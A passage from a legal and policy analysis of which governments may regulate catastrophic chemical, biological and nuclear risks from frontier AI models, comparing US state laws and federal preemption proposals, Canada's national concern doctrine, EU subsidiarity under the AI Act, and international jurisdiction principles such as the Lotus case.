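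Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own plan. But the company decides what the plan contains, and the act doesn't let any official block a model because the plan is weak.

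New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's frontier AI law. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million and charges large developers for the cost of oversight. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

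Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law follows the same template as the other two and mainly adds a yearly outside audit. In the version the state senate passed, the audits start in 2028.

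### The interest the legislatures claimed

California's legislators began SB 53 with 16 findings. They mentioned Californians when describing AI's potential benefits for medicine, wildfire prevention and the state's economy, but referred only to "the public" and to "collective safety" when describing the dangers, including biological attacks. They did not claim that Californians face more danger than anyone else.

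The findings therefore support a real interest but not a greater one. They begin with the statement that California leads the world in AI. This suggests that a host state has a special position, but legislators drew no conclusion from it about responsibility. In court, California's lawyers would have to add that Californians are part of the public, which should be easy to show.

New York's legislators repeated several of these findings almost word for word. The Illinois act opens with definitions and gives no findings. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, gave reasons that any state could give. She said she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" and saw a chance for Illinois to lead the nation, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*.

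| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest claimed | Informing the government and the public about serious risks | Much the same, in similar words | Preventing a catastrophe (sponsor's statement) |
| Required link with the state | None written into the act | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Disclosure duty applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in Illinois |
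| Must the harm happen in the state? | No | No | No |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

California and Illinois send the reports to the officials who would help run the response to a disaster, which fits the argument that states need to know about dangers because they respond first. New York sends them to its financial regulator, which has long experience of supervising large companies but does not handle emergency response.

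The reports would give those officials limited warning, because under all three laws a CBRN incident counts only after the harm has happened. A developer that caught a customer asking for help with a weapon and closed his account in time would probably have no duty to report him. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The laws also do little for states that have not passed one. California's officials may forward a report to the federal government or to "appropriate state agencies", a phrase that does not obviously include a health department in Ohio. New York's office may, but need not, send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include that department. Residents of other states benefit mainly from the published plans and summaries, which anyone can read.

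### How the state laws treat other governments

All three legislatures planned for a federal rule. California may designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own, and a developer that meets that standard then satisfies California's reporting rule. New York has a similar provision but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further and lets developers satisfy the whole act by meeting a suitable federal standard, but only if that standard also requires outside audits.

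These provisions bear on whether states have a distinct interest in regulating. A legislature willing to accept a federal rule in place of its own is claiming an interest in the protection, not in providing it. But each state still decides whether the federal rule is good enough, and a federal law that overrode the states would take that decision away.

California's SB 53 itself preempts any rule that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois likewise reserves AI regulation for the state. Supporters of a national rule could fairly ask why cities should defer to the state if the state need not defer to the federal government. The best reply is that California replaced local rules with a statewide one. That reply works against a federal ban that puts nothing in place of state laws, but not against a federal law that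 imposes similar duties.

### Utah's failed bill

Fiefia's HB 286 would have applied to developers above the same computing threshold and placed its main duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast reports that they would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state AI office within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users if children were likely to use them.

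Fiefia justified state action partly by the absence of federal action. Keith reports that at the Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can use. That argument does not depend on whether Utah faces any special danger.

A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. The White House then called it "unfixable", which suggests that it objected to Utah regulating the subject at all rather than to a particular clause. The bill died in the state senate. This did not obviously hurt Fiefia politically, since he beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent in the June primary. He could bring the bill back as a senator.

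### Attempts to stop the states without a federal rule

Congress's first attempt to stop states from regulating AI was a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate voted down in July 2025. It would have created no federal safety duties in exchange.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which led to the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also withholds some federal broadband grants from any state whose AI laws count as "onerous". In March 2026 the White House released a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

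The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement about state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's on AI discrimination would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right about Colorado, its theory provides little basis for challenging SB 53, because Congress has not created a federal scheme for catastrophic AI risk with which a state law could conflict.

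None of these measures would make anyone safer from an epidemic. They would have states give up their interest, and a national rule would follow later or not at all.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. It was the first serious attempt to offer the states something in return. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

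In exchange, according to the Institute for Law & AI, developers would have had federal transparency and incident-reporting duties much like those in California and New York. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have received $100 million a year and supervised outside auditors.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour oppose the bipartisan draft AI bill, although it also calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), in a copy on ArcaMax, reports an objection from Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the draft would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. The head of another group,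 the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the focus on catastrophic risk but also opposed the preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as the states and, like them, sets no condition on where the victims are. It adds cyber weapons to the CBRN clause and covers any assistance that is not publicly available, whether or not an expert could have given it.

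The sponsors tied several definitions, including those of a foundation model and a frontier developer, to "interstate or foreign commerce", which Congress has the power to regulate, but they did not include findings. Their stated reason for preemption, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, is to prevent a patchwork of state rules. That argument is about the burden on companies, so it would apply even if every CBRN attack hurt people in only one state.

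The bill would require more of the largest developers than any of the three states does. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. They would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the comparison of national benefits and costs that an economist would recommend, but it depends on forecasts that differ enormously. It would also replace the judgements of separate states with a single national one.

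The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by another route. That limit might prevent a repeat of the June action against Anthropic's Fable 5, at least if the government acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

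Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the provision's targets. The ban would have no time limit. A court might have to decide whether California's obligations count as "new", since they would already be in force when the bill passed.

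States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, which should include most ordinary liability law. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it is not one of the three listed subjects. But people hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only under federal law, and only for wilful misconduct.

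The bill would also give states new powers by letting any state's attorney general opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Ohio could then receive reports that California does not have to share with it. There would also be more reports, because a theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. For a state like D in the opening example, with no developers and no AI law, these powers could be more useful than the right to pass its own statute.

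Section 9(b) seems to leave an unintended gap. The ban does not clearly cover a state rule requiring developers to exclude certain virology papers from a model's training data, because such a rule does not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. The state could perhaps impose the rule but could not require an audit to check that companies obeyed it. Another clause suggests that the drafters assumed states could not regulate training. As written, though, the ban clearly removes light duties that burden other states little, and may leave in place heavier rules, which give other states the best reason to complain. Courts could still strike down such a rule on constitutional grounds or because it conflicts with the rest of the act.

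### Trahan's move to a floor

Trahan released her outline for turning section 9(b) into a floor on 19 November 2026. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

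| Measure | Who would regulate catastrophic risk | What states would keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (rejected July 2025) | Nobody, unless Congress passed another law | Little that is specific to AI | Ten years |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | No new regulator | Their laws, unless a court strikes one down, but perhaps not some federal money | Until a president revokes the order |
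| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Laws that do not specifically regulate AI development | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The Commerce Department, with state attorneys general helping to enforce | General laws, and rules on use, children and state purchases | No time limit |
| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | The federal government and any state that wants stricter rules | Any law more protective than the federal one | Not settled |

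### Ceilings, floors and time limits

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. If that rule were a ceiling, it would replace all three state deadlines, and developers would have one rule to follow. If it were a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois in force. If it were a ceiling that expired after three years, the state deadlines would then apply again. California would not need to pass SB 53 again, because the law does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted".

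Supporters of a federal ceiling can accept that each state has a real interest. They can say that Congress has already weighed the danger to Ohioans and Californians together, and that a state that wants stricter rules should persuade Congress. But a ceiling takes away the state's power to act on a different judgement. If its voters will accept less risk than Congress does, or if Congress's rule turns out to be weak, the state can still enforce only the federal rule. The loss is larger when that rule requires little, and the 2025 moratorium would have given states no federal rule to enforce.

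Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA says his goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. The group's economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what one more safety report would cost a frontier developer.

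A federal floor gives more weight to a state's own judgement, because a cautious state may always add protection. As with chemical plant security, a floor suits a light duty, such as a reporting deadline, better than a rule that delays a model's release everywhere. It also protects existing state laws whether or not the state has a special stake, so Vermont would have the same right as California to exceed the federal minimum.

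It can be hard to tell which law is more protective. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require them when a developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need an audit only under the federal rule, while one with $600 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending would need one only under the Illinois rule. Congress could avoid having to compare the laws as a whole by applying the stricter version of each duty to each company, but that would bring back some of the complexity that preemption is meant to remove.

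At the same panel, Alan Butler of EPIC suggested as an alternative that Congress could match the strongest state protections in federal law and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. States would then have little to add, and companies would have close to a single standard.

A time limit makes a state wait to act on its interest without denying that interest. Waiting makes some sense when the evidence is changing quickly, because three years of federal reports and better laboratory trials could show whether stricter rules are worth their cost. But the state's residents are exposed to the danger in the meantime. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is stronger against a broad freeze than against a short limit on subjects that a good federal law already covers.

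### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. The new majority is more likely to prefer a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, to a ceiling, which does not. Trahan's rewrite fits that preference. But the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so a member must reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto a bill that left strict state rules in place.

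More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. The caucus plans to help write AI bills. Keith reports that Fiefia and Butler still doubt a comprehensive law will pass within a year, and that Schruers expects some federal action but questions how comprehensive it will be.

The states may act before Congress does. New York and Illinois will begin applying their laws in January, before the new Congress has had time to pass anything. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and gained full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general's offices in Ohio, Texas and three other states, which would matter if Congress let attorneys general enforce a federal law. If these states copy the existing template, another law will add little burden for developers, but if each adds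 its own audit or testing rule, the case for a federal ceiling on state rules will get stronger.

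## How Canada and the European Union decide which level regulates

Americans argue mostly about whether Congress should take over the regulation of frontier AI, not whether it has the power to. In Canada and the European Union, the central legislature may have to show that the provinces or member countries cannot deal with a problem by themselves before it can regulate. Judges and officials there have therefore had to work out when a harm is too widespread for one province or country to handle.

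### Canada's national concern doctrine

Canada's provinces control property, contracts and most local business, while the federal Parliament legislates on its own list of subjects. Parliament also has a residual power to make laws for the country's "peace, order, and good government". Under this power it can act temporarily in an emergency and gain permanent authority over a matter of *national concern*.

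Contagion has long been a standard example of a matter that concerns the whole country. In 1946 the British judges who then heard Canada's final appeals wrote that "war and pestilence, no doubt, are instances" of such matters. They also mentioned a ban on selling cattle with a contagious disease.

Canadian courts have rarely used the doctrine since, because a broad subject could bring much of what the provinces do under federal control. They have accepted aeronautics and atomic energy as federal subjects but rejected inflation and the brewing of beer. They also rejected the treatment of drug addiction, because a province that offered no treatment would not endanger people in other provinces. Atomic energy is the closest precedent for CBRN weapons, because the judges based federal control of it on its potential for catastrophic harm across provincial and national borders.

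The modern test comes from *R. v. Crown Zellerbach Canada Ltd* (1988). According to Ecolex's summary of the case, a logging company dumped wood waste in a cove inside British Columbia and faced charges under a federal law on dumping at sea. The Supreme Court upheld the law because marine dumping had a "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that set it apart from provincial matters. It was distinct because pollution behaves differently in salt water and an international treaty dealt with it separately. It was indivisible because pollution in provincial waters was closely linked to pollution in federal waters, and nobody could see the boundary between the two.

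The Supreme Court of Canada's *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021) clarified the test. A 2018 federal law had set a minimum price for carbon emissions, with a federal charge that applied only where a province's own price was too low. Three provinces challenged it, and six of the nine judges upheld it. The test now has three steps:

1. The matter must be important enough to Canada as a whole to deserve consideration.
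2. It must be single, distinct and indivisible. This means that it is specific, that it differs in kind from provincial matters, and that the provinces are unable to deal with it.
3. The harm of leaving Parliament without the power must outweigh the intrusion on the provinces.

*Provincial inability* means that the provinces lack the constitutional power to pass such a law, even together. It also requires that leaving out one province would endanger the scheme elsewhere, and that one province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside it. A serious risk of future harm is enough, but inefficiency and extra cost are not. The sponsors of the American FRONTIER Act want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, a reason that would fail this part of the test in Canada.

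The Court also held that the "mere growth or extent of a problem across Canada" does not make it a federal matter. In 1913, judges had ruled that the insurance industry's great growth was not enough to let Parliament regulate it.

### Applying the test to frontier models

Suppose Parliament required anyone offering a frontier model in Canada to have minimum safeguards against biological misuse, but applied this rule only in provinces without an equally strict one.

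The federal government would have to supply evidence at every step. For carbon pricing it could cite a broad consensus among international expert bodies. The evidence on AI is weaker, since the best laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners. But at the first step the government would only have to show that the matter deserves consideration, and Anthropic's conclusion that one of its models might help someone make a known weapon would probably be enough.

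Much would depend on how Parliament defined the matter. "AI safety" might fail as inflation did, for being too broad and combining many subjects, several of them provincial. Biological misuse of models above a computing threshold has clearer limits, much as the line between salt and fresh water limited the dumping law. The Biological Weapons Convention would help show that the matter is international, although signing a treaty gives Parliament no new power to carry it out.

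Provincial inability looks fairly easy to show for a contagious virus. The provinces could agree on common safeguards, but any of them could later withdraw, so they could not guarantee a national minimum. The Court accepted this argument about carbon prices. It also accepted that a low price in one province could undermine the others because polluting businesses might move there. AI developers could likewise move to a province with weaker safeguards. And if Ontario failed to regulate a careless developer, a resulting epidemic could kill people in every other province.

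The argument is weaker for a province with no developers. A company would probably not build a less safe model just for Prince Edward Island, so the lack of a law there might make little difference, and federal lawyers would need evidence that it made one.

A chemical weapon is a harder case because the gas would stay in one area. In a 1997 case about toxic substances, the judges who considered the point treated purely local effects as an obstacle to federal power under this doctrine. But provincial inability also depends on what happens when a province fails to regulate. If weak rules in Ontario let a model help someone attack Vancouver, people outside Ontario would suffer from Ontario's failure. The model's spread across provinces might therefore support federal power even when the harm is local, though no court seems to have decided this.

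At the last step, a minimum safeguard would probably pass because provinces could still choose how to meet it, but a federal licence for every use of AI in schools, shops and hospitals would probably fail.

Parliament might not need the doctrine. In the 1997 case, the Court upheld the federal controls as criminal law. A federal AI bill that died in January 2025 also relied on other powers, since it aimed to regulate trade in AI systems between provinces and countries and prohibit some dangerous conduct.

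### Manitoba and the pollution from upstream

A province harmed by another's neglect has little power to respond with its own law. In the early 1970s, mercury from chemical plants in Saskatchewan and Ontario reached Manitoba's waters and damaged its fisheries. Manitoba passed a law that made such plants liable, even if their own province had allowed the discharge.

Manitoba lost by four votes to three in *Interprovincial Co-operatives* (1976). Justice Pigeon held in the leading opinion that a province cannot legislate about acts done elsewhere, even if those acts send damaging pollution into the province. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Oldman River Society Case*, the decision meant that only the federal government could prevent acts in one province from harming another.

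In the opening example, a Canadian province in D's position could probably set conditions on models that companies sell to its residents, but it could not set safety rules for training in A just because an epidemic might arrive from there. The ruling did not deny that Manitoba had something at stake, but in effect it made Manitoba's inability to protect itself a reason for Parliament to act.

### What the dissenting judges feared

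The carbon case was close. The law firm Blakes counts 14 appellate judges across four courts who thought the law constitutional and 10 who did not.

Justice Brown, who would have struck down the federal law, argued that emissions are divisible because officials can trace them to the province they come from, and the national total is just the sum of the provincial totals. He did not think that harm crossing a border was enough to make the subject federal. He also saw a contradiction in applying the law only where a province had not passed something similar, because this implied that the subject was provincial.

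Brown feared what he called supervisory federalism, in which provinces may use their powers only in ways the federal cabinet approves. He thought Parliament could then regulate health, local trade or natural resources by describing its rules as national minimum standards. Justice Rowe agreed and called the doctrine a power of last resort.

Brown's point about tracing applies even better to AI than to carbon, because there are few frontier developers and their locations are known. His point about adding up provincial totals applies less well, because provincial outbreaks in an epidemic are not independent, and each case can cause others elsewhere. *Constitutional Law and the Politics of Carbon Pricing in Canada*, from the Canadian think tank IRPP, makes a related argument about the climate, treating the chance of self-reinforcing warming as perhaps the clearest example of a systemic risk.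 The spread of a contagious virus reinforces itself in a similar way.

Justice Côté accepted the majority's test and agreed that Parliament could set minimum carbon prices, but she objected that this law let the cabinet rewrite large parts of it. An AI law could easily face the same objection, because models change quickly and Parliament would be tempted to let ministers update the safeguards.

### Subsidiarity in the European Union

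The European Union has only the powers that its 27 member countries have given it by treaty. Where it shares a power with them, it must also follow the principle of *subsidiarity* in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. Under this principle, the EU may act only if the member countries cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the "scale or effects of the proposed action".

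The wording of the subsidiarity principle refers to the scale of the action, which may differ from the scale of the harm. A chlorine attack in Lyon would do its physical damage in Lyon. But a French rule that changed how a company trained its model would affect users in all 27 EU countries, and without a French rule, someone could use the model to plan an attack in Spain. An EU rule on models could therefore satisfy subsidiarity even if the weapon did only local damage, but an EU takeover of Lyon's ambulance service could not, because France can run ambulances adequately itself.

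In practice, subsidiarity is a weak limit on EU lawmaking. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law. If enough of them object, the Commission, the EU's executive, must review the draft but need not withdraw it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, seems never to have struck down a law for violating subsidiarity.

The EU also needs a specific power for each law. The AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the EU's internal market work. The EU has much less power to harmonise national laws solely to protect public health. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising, largely because much of the ban did not help the market work. The main legal basis for EU regulation of AI is therefore the need to avoid a patchwork of national laws, an argument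 that is not enough to show provincial inability in Canada.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act sets uniform rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The act's introductory recitals include CBRN weapons among the risks. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign developers that put such models on the EU market.

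Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules. The Commission can demand documents, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI. Member countries sit on a board that advises the Commission, and developers must send incident reports to national authorities "as appropriate".

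This arrangement takes the decision away from the country where a developer is based. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's best-known developers, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general models. France cannot excuse Mistral from the act's duties on CBRN risk or easily add to them.

### Routes to a stricter national rule

Article 114 leaves members a few ways to depart from common rules.

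| What a country may do | Permitted reasons | Main conditions | Use for CBRN risk from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an existing law | Public security, health, the environment and some others | The law is older than the EU rule, and the Commission approves it | Only for a law from before the AI Act, and no country appears to have had one |
| Introduce a new law | The environment or the workplace | New scientific evidence, a problem specific to the country that arose after the EU rule, and Commission approval | Very unlikely |
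| Report a public health problem | Public health | The Commission must consider proposing a change | Available, but the country gains no power to act alone |

The Commission normally has six months to decide on a national law, and if it makes no decision in that time, the law is treated as approved. It must also check that the law is not a disguised barrier to trade.

EU countries can keep existing national laws much more easily than they can introduce new ones. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that Denmark could justify keeping its limits on food additives because it judged the health risk differently from the EU's legislators, even without new evidence. Under that ruling, a country's lower tolerance for risk is a legitimate reason to keep a law. But if Denmark first became worried about AI and biological weapons in 2026, judging the risk differently would not be enough to justify a new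 law.

To introduce a new law, an EU country must show something very close to a distinct interest. The Austrian region of Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops in the early 2000s and pointed to its many small and organic farms. The Commission refused because it saw no new evidence and no problem specific to the region, and the EU's courts upheld the refusal. The problem need not be unique to one country. In a 2007 case about Dutch limits on diesel soot, the EU's lower court looked mainly at whether the common standards suited local conditions.

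A virus that threatened every European equally would fail this requirement. A country with a large cattle industry could argue that it was unusually exposed to foot-and-mouth disease, but it would have to present this as an environmental problem, because health is not a permitted reason for a new law. It would also have to explain why the common safeguards on models were inadequate for its own conditions, which would be difficult because a model helps an attacker about equally wherever he lives.

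### National security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security is therefore a reason to leave power with the member states in the EU, whereas in the United States it is cited as a reason to move power from the states to the federal government.

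Preventing a biological attack would surely count as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the Court of Justice said that national security includes preventing terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. But it held that a government cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. The EU privacy rules in that case covered a law requiring private companies to keep records, though they might not cover spying that intelligence agencies do themselves.

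By the same reasoning, French intelligence officers could test a model for dangerous abilities or watch a suspect who was using it. A French law that made developers delay their models for three months would probably still have to comply with EU law, even if its only purpose was to stop terrorism.

### What the members keep

In Canada, which level regulates depends on how one province's failure to act would affect the others. In the EU, it depends on whether common rules would achieve more than separate national ones and help the market to work. A very large number of possible deaths is not enough by itself to justify federal or EU regulation, though it makes Canada's requirement of grave consequences much easier to meet.

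Canadian provinces can keep considerable power after Parliament acts. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that both levels may legislate about the same facts when each has a "compelling interest", with federal law prevailing in a conflict. If Parliament set minimum AI safeguards, a province could therefore require stricter ones. Provinces would have much less power if the courts treated frontier AI like atomic energy, where federal control extends even to labour relations at nuclear plants. Parliament might then also control protection for employees of AI companies who report dangers.

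An EU member has less freedom to add its own rules but more influence over the common ones. Its government votes on new EU laws, although other members can outvote it. It can also sue the Commission in the Court of Justice for unlawfully failing to act, and unlike a state suing in an American federal court, it does not have to prove its own injury. If the Commission had a legal duty to act against a dangerous model and did nothing, Denmark could sue without showing that Danes were in more danger than anyone else.

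## When a country may regulate AI developed abroad

Denmark can ask the European Commission to act against a dangerous model, but Brazil has no such body to ask. If a company in California trains a model that worries Brazil's government, Brazil can write its own rules, though international law limits which foreign companies those rules may cover.

Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, distinguishes three powers. A country *prescribes* when it makes a rule, *adjudicates* when its courts apply the rule to someone, and *enforces* when it compels obedience. Brazil might have the right to make a rule for the Californian company but no lawful way to enforce it.

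### The *Lotus* case

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him for manslaughter alongside the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. France objected that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for something he had done on a French ship.

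The two countries took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the trial, while Turkey argued that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that countries make international law by agreeing to it, so nobody should presume limits on their independence, and they have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad. It also noted that the effects of the collision occurred on the Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory.

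The judges had split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. In *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, the American judge objected only to a Turkish law that covered foreigners who harmed Turks abroad. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* took the much stricter view that no country's criminal law can bind anyone outside its territory.

Countries later reversed the result for collisions at sea through treaties that let only the ship's own country or the officer's prosecute. Most lawyers have also moved away from Turkey's starting point and now expect a country to name a recognised connection with whatever it regulates. The *Restatement (Fourth)* of American foreign relations law, a 2018 summary by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, calls this a "genuine connection". Ryngaert explains that it usually means territory, nationality, national security, or the interest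 all countries share in suppressing certain crimes. He regrets that the drafters did not define it further, because some territorial links are very weak, such as a payment between foreigners that passes through an American bank only because it is in dollars.

### When an effect is enough

A country can also regulate conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect within its territory", according to the *Restatement (Fourth)*, as quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. Most leading cases are about competition law, because companies can fix prices in one country and overcharge customers in another.

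In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen American states accused London reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies, of agreeing not to cover certain environmental policies in the United States. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The U.S. Supreme Court held that American competition law covers foreign conduct that was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States and did. A 1982 statute in some cases also requires the effect to be "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable", and the Court thought the alleged conduct met that standard too.

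The EU's highest court accepts less certain effects. Intel, the American chip maker, had made agreements with the Chinese company Lenovo as part of a strategy to keep laptops with a rival's chips off the market. Intel argued that agreements about chips for delivery in China could have only a negligible effect in Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2017) held that EU law applies when conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that showing probable effects is enough to meet the foreseeability requirement. The court also considered Intel's worldwide strategy as a whole, not just the few laptops that might have reached Europe. It sent the case back to a lower court for other reasons.

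A country can regulate AI developed abroad even if other countries are affected just as badly, provided the effect at home is substantial. In the terms used earlier for American states, it needs only a real interest. In the 1990s a group of vitamin makers raised prices around the world, and the United States, the EU, Canada and Australia all punished them. Similarly, Denmark would not have to show that an epidemic had hurt Danes more than Swedes.

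### One developer in three situations

Suppose a developer in country A has been careless about biological misuse, and nobody has yet used its model in an attack. The strength of country D's claim to regulate the developer depends on whether and how the model reaches D.

| Ground | Developer sells access in D | Developer releases open weights | No link except a possible attack on D |
|---|---|---|---|
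| Territory | Strong | Arguable | None |
| Effects in D | Arguable, but D rarely needs it | Arguable | Weak |
| Vital national interests | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Nationality of the victims | None until somebody is hurt | None until somebody is hurt | None until somebody is hurt |
| Universal jurisdiction | None | None | None |

A developer that sells access in D is doing business there, so D can set conditions on the sale. Some of these conditions may cover work the company does abroad, just as a country that imports meat can require foreign slaughterhouses to be clean. D's claim to regulate is weaker when a rule has less to do with what the company sells in D. D could require tests of the model its residents use, but it would need another ground for regulating a model the company sells only in Japan.

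Open-weight models are a harder case. D can argue that the developer supplied the model to everyone who downloaded it in D, but the developer can answer that it published a file at home and did nothing in D. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. The local company's liability for bad advice is fairly clear, but the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. D could also base jurisdiction on effects within its territory, since anyone who releases a model to the world can foresee downloads in D. But an epidemic would follow only if someone else decided to commit a crime, so a court might not call the effect direct or immediate.

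The remaining three grounds fit an attacker much better than a careless company. A country may protect its vital interests by punishing foreigners for acts abroad that are "directed against the security of the state", in the words of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the 1987 version of the same summary. Spying on the country and forging its currency are the usual examples. This covers a man who plans to release a virus in D's capital, but not a company that sells a general-purpose model and hopes nobody will misuse it, because the company has not directed any act against D.

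Some countries also prosecute foreigners who attack their citizens abroad. The *Lotus* judges left open whether the victims' nationality was enough to justify prosecution, and countries have since accepted it mainly for terrorism and other serious crimes. The victims' nationality is a poor basis for a safety rule, because any country's citizens might be among the victims of a future epidemic.

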